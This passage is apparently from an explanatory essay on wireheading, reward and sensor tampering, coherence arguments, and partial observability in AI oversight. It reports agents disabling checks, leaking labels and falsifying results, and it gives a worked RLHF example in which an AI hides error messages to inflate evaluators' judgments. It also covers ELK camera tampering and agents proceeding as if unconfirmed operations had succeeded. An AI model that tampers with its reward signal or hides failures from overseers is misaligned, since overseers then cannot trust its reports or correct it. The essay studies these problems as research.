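The third and fourth assumptions depend on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose it assigns the camera hypothesis a probability of one in a million, controlling the camera would add 0.5 to its reward at each step, and testing the hypothesis would reduce its reward by 1. The expected gain is 0.0000025 over five steps, which is too little to justify the test, but 50 over 100 million steps. A short horizon therefore protects against tampering, and the further ahead the agent plans, the stronger its bias towards the intended hypothesis has to be to prevent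 it.

Turner's later view of reward also challenges this argument, because an agent merely shaped by training may have no hypotheses about reward. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games. The agent has to learn during each game what counts as success, so it must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. That observation then functions as a reward, and the agent may be able to interfere with it.

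This reply is persuasive for agents that must discover new goals as they go, but much less so for an agent that repeats one kind of task. Cohen accepts that narrow training can produce an agent that simply wants to win at chess, which he describes as having an enormous bias towards the hypothesis that reward comes from winning. The dispute is therefore about the third assumption and which biases training produces.

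Some AI agents already alter measurements. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) cites earlier studies in which agents disabled checks in code, leaked the correct labels or falsified intermediate results. Agents that rewrite their own *harness*, the software around the model, pose an additional risk because later versions inherit the changes. These cases show that agents tamper but not that they value reward, because on Turner's account the tampering could also come from habits that earned reward in training.

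*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as a special case of *reward hacking*, in which an agent exploits flaws in its reward. A better task specification can prevent ordinary reward hacking, but on this account, preventing wireheading requires a design in which the agent cannot gain control of its reward signal.

### Goals about a learned model

Another approach is to have the agent treat reward as evidence about value, which removes the incentive to fake it. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes the *inner reward*, which is the true value of the world state, from the observed reward, which has passed through a function the agent may have altered. Suppose the inner reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the sensor is unaltered, observing a 1 proves that the inner reward is 1. If the agent has set the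 sensor to always report 1, the same observation leaves the probability at one half, so the agent would gain nothing by tampering.

In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch compares AIXI's behavior to trying to raise bars on a screen by any available means, without connecting the bars to any pattern in the world. Heinisch replaces the reward with a utility function that assigns a value to the complete history of actions and percepts. Because the history includes actions, the function can give a low value to histories in which the agent programmed a delusion box. Daniel Dewey proposed a similar agent, which scores predicted futures with its current utility function. *Embedded Agency* reports that this change eliminates the problem of wireheading, while many other strategies against it fail.

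The designer now has to specify in advance which histories are valuable. Heinisch considers this strictly harder than providing rewards, since summing the rewards is just one possible utility function. A reader of the proposal commented that the agent still has only sensory data to tell real utility from apparent utility.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, goes a step further and defines the goal on the hidden states of a model that the agent learns:

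u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u(h, z), summed over all possible sequences z of hidden states

Here h is the history and q is the most probable model given that history. The agent first learns q in a training period. It then matches the designer's description, such as "the variable that the sensor observes", to a variable in q, and pursues the goal from then on.

In one of Hibbard's examples, a hidden variable keeps its value for four steps before a random draw replaces it, like a light that a coin toss sets anew every four steps. The agent guesses the light's next state, and it can override its sensor to show any reading. If it watches the light, it guesses correctly on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average accuracy of 0.875. If it always overrides the sensor, it loses track of the light and is right only half the time.

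| Goal | Average if it watches the light | Average if it overrides the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| The guess matches the reading | 0.875 | 1 |
| The guess matches the light | 0.875 | 0.5 |

An agent whose goal is for its guess to match the sensor reading makes the reading agree with the guess. Hibbard's agent has the goal of guessing the state of the world correctly, so it leaves the sensor alone because it needs accurate readings to guess well.

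Hibbard gives examples but no general proof. The agent in the table protects its sensor because the light keeps changing unpredictably. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model would place no value on further observations. It would have no reason to keep its sensor accurate, although it would also gain nothing by faking the readings.

### Tampering with the goal or with its input

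Moving the goal out of the percept and into the agent can give the agent a reason to tamper with the goal itself. Heinisch considers an agent that is offered maximal utility from then on if it becomes a simpleton that always takes the same action. The agent accepts if it judges everything by the utility function it will have at the end. If it adds up the utility it will experience at each step, it accepts if the later gains outweigh the present loss. Hibbard proves that an agent that judges by its present utility function keeps that function, assuming that the agent changes it only for a strict improvement and that the world cannot alter the agent's program.

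Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with a reward function from tampering with its input. In their example of input tampering, an agent on a grid is meant to push a diamond into a goal area. Its reward is the number of diamonds it sees there, and it sees only four squares at a time. Each visit to a special square adds a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. A fifth fake clears them all. The agent gets the most reward by covering its view with four fakes and walking to the goal area.

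Their remedy, which builds on Hibbard's, computes the reward from the agent's belief state. The agent saw the real diamond before it added any fakes, and it can clear its view again. Its model has to track where the real diamond is to predict what the agent will see then. A reward function based on this part of the belief state gives no reward for the fakes.

This works only if the reward function matches the way the agent's model encodes beliefs. Suppose the model records 90% confidence that a light is on as (0.9, 0.1), and after further training records the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function that rewards a high first number would then reward the agent when it believes the light is off. An agent that accounts for such changes when planning may try to prevent further training of its model. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that ignores these changes when planning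 has no incentive to prevent training, if the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

The observations must also reveal, at least sometimes, whether the agent has done the task, because the belief comes entirely from the history.

### When the model has no lamp in it

Suppose a switch controls a lamp, a sensor detects whether the lamp is on, and nobody covers or overrides the sensor during training. Two models fit the agent's experience. In the first, the switch changes the lamp, and the sensor reading depends on the lamp. In the second, the switch changes the reading directly, and there is no lamp. If the second model is three bits shorter, its prior weight is eight times as large, and an agent like Hibbard's, which uses only the most probable model, adopts it.

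The designer has specified the goal as "the lamp is on", and the closest match in the model is its only variable, the reading. When the agent later discovers an override that sets the reading to "on", using it counts as switching on the lamp. The goal was meant to be about the model but is now about the observation, so the agent again has an incentive to use the delusion box.

Hibbard's agents avoid this because they try the override during training. Whenever they release it, the reading returns to a value that something must have stored while the override was on, and only a model with a hidden variable explains this. A designer could therefore provide such evidence by letting the agent cover its sensor for a few steps and then uncover it. A picture glued permanently over the camera would not provide it.

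A goal can also stop applying when the agent's model improves. Xu and Hubinger describe a version of Alice who values certain states of a three-dimensional world and then learns that the world has four dimensions. Her goal no longer applies to anything in her model, so she has to work out what it should now mean. Hibbard acknowledges that a designer's description may match nothing in the learned model, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching, but he expects designers to know enough about the physical world to avoid this.

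Even a correct concept can be too loosely defined. *Embedded Agency* warns that merely decent object recognition could lead back to wireheading. A recogniser that identifies lamps in ordinary rooms may also classify some strange patterns as lamps, and an agent that searches for the highest score is likely to find such patterns.

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, replies that an agent with an inaccurate model has simpler problems than wireheading. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. He could correct that mistake by looking more closely, because pistols and hair dryers produce different observations. But looking more closely would not correct an agent that had adopted the counter program when its designer wanted a lamp lit.

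## What do alignment researchers mean by state and observation?

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, often use the words "state" and "observation" without defining them in a formal model. This is a problem when an argument is valid for one meaning but not another.

### World states or whole histories?

According to one influential argument, highly capable agents must pursue goals, because an agent with inconsistent preferences would keep making choices that leave it worse off by its own standards. Researchers call this a *coherence argument*.

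The usual starting point is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about preferences between lotteries, which assign probabilities to a set of outcomes. The theorem has four axioms. One of them, *transitivity*, requires an agent that prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. An agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms behaves as if it maximised the expected value of a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome.

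The theorem does not specify what an outcome is. Richard Ngo distinguishes two possibilities in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). An outcome can be a world state, which he describes as a snapshot of the universe at a single instant, or a *world-trajectory*, which is everything that happens in the universe from beginning to end. Unlike AIXI's histories, a world-trajectory includes events the agent never observes.

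In Ngo's example, an agent pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. Suppose the traveller starts with $150 and could have stayed in any of the cities. If outcomes are world states, the payments seem to reveal three preferences:

- San Jose with $100 over San Francisco with $150;
- Berkeley with $50 over San Jose with $100;
- San Francisco with nothing over Berkeley with $50.

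By transitivity, the traveller prefers San Francisco with nothing to San Francisco with $150. This is incoherent for anyone who would rather have more money in the same city.

Now suppose that outcomes are whole histories, and that the traveller values a completed round trip at $200 and an unfinished one at nothing:

| History | Value of the trip | Money left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in San Francisco | 0 | 150 | 150 |
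| Stops in San Jose | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Stops in Berkeley | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Completes the round trip | 200 | 0 | 200 |

Paying for the next leg is now the best choice in every city, so the traveller's behaviour is coherent even though it hasn't changed.

Rohin Shah gives a general version of this construction in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. For any policy, one can define a utility function that assigns 1 to each action the policy would take after the history so far, and 0 to every other action. The policy maximises this function by definition, so even a robot that only twitches is an expected utility maximiser.

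### What is left of the argument

The coherence argument has two steps. The first is that capable agents will look like expected utility maximisers, and the second is that such agents pursue goals, which is dangerous if the goals are even slightly wrong. If outcomes are histories, the first step is true of the twitching robot too, so the second doesn't follow. If outcomes are world states, the second step is more plausible, but the theorem doesn't imply that an agent's utility function must be about world states, so that has to be assumed separately.

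Shah does not conclude that the theorem is empty. Most of its axioms concern lotteries, and an observer who sees only an agent's actual behavior learns little about its preferences between lotteries. He also agrees that nobody would build an intelligent robot that only twitches, but points out that this is a fact about the people who build robots, not about intelligence.

The assumption that utility depends on world states also excludes some ordinary goals. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. No snapshot of the world is certain to show whether she has succeeded, because records can disappear or be false. Someone who wants to play a whole song would likewise not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest.

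If the snapshots are detailed enough, the assumption does not even make the traveller incoherent. She comes home older and with memories of the trip, so she is not in the state she started in. She can consistently prefer San Francisco with memories and no money to San Francisco with $150 and no memories. She counts as incoherent only if we ignore such details and keep just the features that people consider important. Ngo has since said that he is no longer confident his two definitions are useful, though he stands by the essay's general argument.

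Steven Byrnes uses a third definition in his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 2*. An agent has *consequentialist preferences* if it chooses between plans by the state of the world when the plan is finished, or long after. Other preferences can also depend on what happens along the way. Byrnes strongly expects superintelligent AI to have some consequentialist preferences, but thinks it could have others too, which might make it safer. He thinks the argument that such an AI will behave like a utility maximiser assumes that its preferences are purely consequentialist. He attributed this assumption to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised coherence arguments, but added a caveat after a commenter said he had misread Yudkowsky.

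Defenders of the argument can make a weaker claim. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, treats coherence as a pressure on agents rather than a proof about them. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests that competition may select for agents that are well described as maximising something, and adds that reinforcement learning gives an agent an explicit objective in training. These are reasonable grounds for expecting agents to have goals, but they are empirical claims about how agents arise. Elliott Thornley goes further in *There are no coherence theorems*, denying that any theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility or else risk choosing a strategy worse than an available alternative.

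Limited computing power is another reason to expect goals about states. *Math for AI safety* criticises the classical picture for assuming that agents can maximise over an exponentially large space of trajectories. With ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences of actions. If rewards depend only on states, a planner can reuse its calculations whenever two sequences lead to the same state, which it often can't do if rewards depend on the whole history. Planning for goals about states therefore takes less computation, but this doesn't rule out simple goals about histories, such as never pressing a certain button.

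### The parts of an agent

Some researchers define an agent by its internal structure instead of its preferences. *Agent*, a page in the wiki of the research group Dovetail, lists five parts, each of which has an approximate counterpart in a formal model:

| Part | Closest counterpart | What the counterpart lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A boundary | The Cartesian boundary of AIXI | Leaks, which Critch's measures can describe |
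| Input and output channels | The sets of observations and actions | Channels that change over time |
| A world model | The rules of a POMDP and a belief state | Models that are entangled with planning |
| A representation of values | The utility function in Hibbard's agent | Values that the agent stores only vaguely |
| A mechanism for choosing actions | AIXI's planning formula | Any limit on computing time |

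Dovetail's definition allows for all these complications by using the ideal agent as a reference point and placing real agents some distance from it.

Models that define an agent as a policy have no counterpart for the list as a whole. A machine that plans its moves and one that looks up the same moves in an enormous table have the same policy, so they count as the same agent in these models, but only the first has all five parts. Dovetail calls the problem of deriving the parts from other conditions the *agent structure problem*.

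It argues informally that an agent that reliably improves the world in many environments needs a world model, because the agent must find out which environment it is in. But a robot that follows a painted line to the exit succeeds in every building that has such a line, without a model of any of them. Richens and colleagues needed much stronger assumptions for their proof about world models.

The definition also implies a position in the dispute about coherence, because it describes a dangerous agent as one that "strongly optimizes the state of the world". An agent with the goal of the thousand-year book fits this description only if the state includes a reliable record of the past.

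Arbital's definition of a *Cartesian agent* requires only the first two parts. Arbital adds that alignment writers usually associate such agents with pursuing sensory rewards. Xu and Hubinger's four kinds of goal show that this association does not follow from the definition.

### When the observer is a person

In some alignment problems, the relevant observations are a human overseer's. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes an AI model that learns to predict what cameras and other sensors will show. A planning program then searches for actions whose predicted results look good to people. Some of these actions would tamper with the cameras. The open problem is how to train the model to report the information it has about events that the cameras don't show.

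*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, uses the example of a diamond in a vault. The aim is to distinguish predictions in which the diamond actually stays in the vault from predictions in which someone tampers with the cameras so that it only appears to stay.

The location of the diamond is part of the world state, and the camera image is the overseers' observation. Anything the model has inferred about the tampering is part of its internal state. The model can have this information even if it receives the same images as the overseers, because it may infer from a plan that someone will put a screen in front of the camera.

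Saying that the model "knows" about the screen assumes that something inside it corresponds to the screen. As the counter program showed, accurate predictions do not guarantee this.

*Some Hacky ELK Ideas* describes "messing with the sensors" as decoupling what people can observe from the parts of the world they are interested in. To detect this decoupling, it is better to check whether the camera image would change if somebody took the diamond than to measure the mutual information between the image and the diamond's location. If the diamond never moves, there is no uncertainty about its location to reduce, so the mutual information is zero even for a camera that works properly.

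### Feedback from a partial view

Developers train many language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare examples of a model's behaviour and the model learns to produce what they prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens if the evaluators see only part of that behaviour. In the paper's formal setup, the AI sees the complete world state and the evaluators do not, whereas POMDPs are usually used to study an agent that has only a partial view.

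The evaluators form beliefs about what happened and judge it by its expected value under those beliefs. Let J be the actual average value of a policy, and J_obs its average value as it appears to the evaluators. Then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

where E⁺ is the average amount by which they overestimate what happened and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it. If observations have no random errors, standard RLHF with unlimited data favours the policy with the highest J_obs.

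For example, suppose an AI has to install some software, and the evaluators see only a log. The installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 4, a visible failure −1, a hidden failure −2 and no attempt 0. The AI can hide error messages, in which case a failure leaves the same empty log as no attempt. When the evaluators see an empty log, they think there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, so they value the log at −0.2.

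| Action | Actual value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Don't install | 0 | −0.2 |
| Install and show errors | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 1 | 1.9 |

RLHF would teach the AI to hide errors. With these numbers, evaluators would prefer the AI to show errors only if they thought there was more than a 50% chance that it had failed when the log was empty.

Lang and colleagues prove that a policy that looks best to evaluators but isn't must mislead them or waste effort on impressing them. Compared with a policy that is best but doesn't look it, this policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so it must have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻ or both. They call the increase in E⁺ *deceptive inflation* and the decrease in E⁻ *overjustification*. A doctoral student overjustifies by spending an entire weekly meeting on past work to impress a supervisor, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

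The theorem assumes that the evaluators don't know the AI's policy. If they knew it exactly and understood the environment perfectly, they would expect errors to be hidden and judge the policy correctly, even from an empty log. Real evaluators have some of this knowledge, but not all of it.

Taking the evaluators' beliefs into account helps, but it may not be enough. Suppose that a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI would have hidden errors, and the evaluators consider both equally likely. Their feedback depends only on the average value of the two kinds of success, so values of 4 and 4 would produce the same feedback as values of 0 and 8. In four small tests with simulated evaluators, the standard method never found the best policy. A method that was given the evaluators' beliefs found it three times, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes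 to luck.

Later work changed how both the evaluators' beliefs and their observations are modeled. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, consider it unrealistic to assume that people assign probabilities to entire sequences of world states. Their evaluators instead judge how strongly features such as "the robot grasped the ball" are present. In an earlier experiment, a simulated robot hand sometimes earned approval by hovering in front of a ball, because evaluators watching the video thought it had grasped the ball. A system that accounted for this mistake could treat the approval as a reward for grasping.

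Lang and Forré define an observation as whatever the evaluator receives, which can be the complete trajectory. An evaluator may read every line of a flawed proof and still believe it is correct. Showing the evaluator more would not correct this mistake, because the evaluator lacks the skill to find the flaw.

Feedback determines the evaluators' values if their beliefs cover enough combinations of features. Suppose there are two features, "software installed" and "log tidy". If evaluators always believe both are present or both are absent, their feedback reveals only the combined value of the two. To separate the values, it is enough to have one case in which they believe the software is installed but the log is untidy. Lang and Forré concede that nobody can specify people's beliefs exactly. They prove that a more flexible model of those beliefs can sometimes replace the exact one. They suggest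 building the flexible model from a large AI model, but have not tested this.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies cases where a human and an AI assistant both have incomplete observations. It proves that an assistant that acts optimally for the human must sometimes interfere with the human's observations, even if the human also acts optimally. If the human considers only immediate outcomes, the assistant may also interfere to learn the human's preferences, but it has no reason to do this if the human can communicate them directly.

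### Hidden state in tests of tool-using agents

Tests of AI agents that use software tools define state and observation more concretely. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) considers an agent that sends a request to a server. The server carries it out, but its reply gets lost and the agent sees only a timeout, just as it would have if the server had done nothing. Repeating the request might duplicate a payment, while giving up might leave the task unfinished.

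Here the state is the condition of the server and its records, and the observation is everything that the interface shows the agent. Wang calls a situation *operationally ambiguous* if two histories look the same to the agent but no action is safe after both. Better reasoning cannot guarantee a safe choice in such a situation, but a better interface can. It could tell the agent whether the server carried out the request, or it could make repetition harmless. For instance, if the server ignored a second request with the same number, the agent could safely repeat the request without learning the hidden state.

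Wang tested three language models with different interfaces to the same system. Interfaces with safeguards, such as making repeated actions harmless, reduced duplicate effects by 57 percentage points. Letting agents verify results reduced false final reports by 28 points. Wang deliberately caused the failures in these tests, so the figures don't measure how often such failures occur in practice.

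Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AGIBenchmark*, tested whether agents look for hidden information when they can get it. They gave 15 language models 12 tasks that involve changing something, such as booking a train or refunding a customer. The first attempt at the crucial operation returned an unclear status such as "pending". Each task had two versions, one in which the operation had taken effect and one in which it had not. The agent could find out which by checking, for example, its list of bookings.

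| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary task with a clear reply | 70 of 180 |
| Unclear reply, operation took effect | 67 of 180 |
| Unclear reply, operation did not take effect | 14 of 180 |

The agents received an unclear reply in 310 runs. In 235 of those runs, they neither made a successful check nor successfully repeated the operation. Many seem to have carried on as if the operation had worked, which did little harm if it had actually worked.

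Zhu and colleagues write the environment's state as s and use a separate symbol, w, for whether the first attempt takes effect. A POMDP would include w in the world state. The scoring program uses the final state and a log of events to determine whether an agent has reached its goal, and does not use the agent's description of its own actions. The agent, its scorer and a human reader of its report can therefore have different observations of the same run.

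### One claim, two meanings

Suppose an agent books a ticket, sees a timeout and books again. A reviewer who finds two tickets concludes that the agent "chose the wrong action for its state". Whether this is true depends on which state the reviewer means.

Let a duplicate ticket cost 1 and a missing ticket cost 3. Given everything the agent has seen, there is a 60% chance that the first booking worked. Booking again then has an expected cost of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and stopping has an expected cost of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. If the agent can also check its bookings first, at a cost of 0.1, checking is best. The table shows whether booking again without checking was right:

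| Situation | Judged by the world state | Judged by the agent state |
|---|---|---|
| No way to check, first booking worked | Wrong | Right |
| No way to check, first booking failed | Right | Right |
| Cheap check, first booking worked | Wrong | Wrong |
| Cheap check, first booking failed | Right | Wrong |

In the first row, if the reviewer means the world state, the agent made a mistake, and its developers might try to train it to choose better. If the reviewer means the agent state, the agent did the best it could, and the developers should improve the booking system instead. In the last row, a reviewer who looks only at the world state would overlook a careless agent that got lucky. Zhu and colleagues account for this by running every task in both versions, because an agent that always repeats the operation creates a duplicate in one of them.

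Using "state" loosely is harmless when every plausible meaning leads to the same conclusion. In noughts and crosses, both players see the whole board, and the board determines which moves are possible and who has won. A player who chooses "the best move for this state" makes the same choice whether "state" means the board, the player's view of it or the player's memory of the game.
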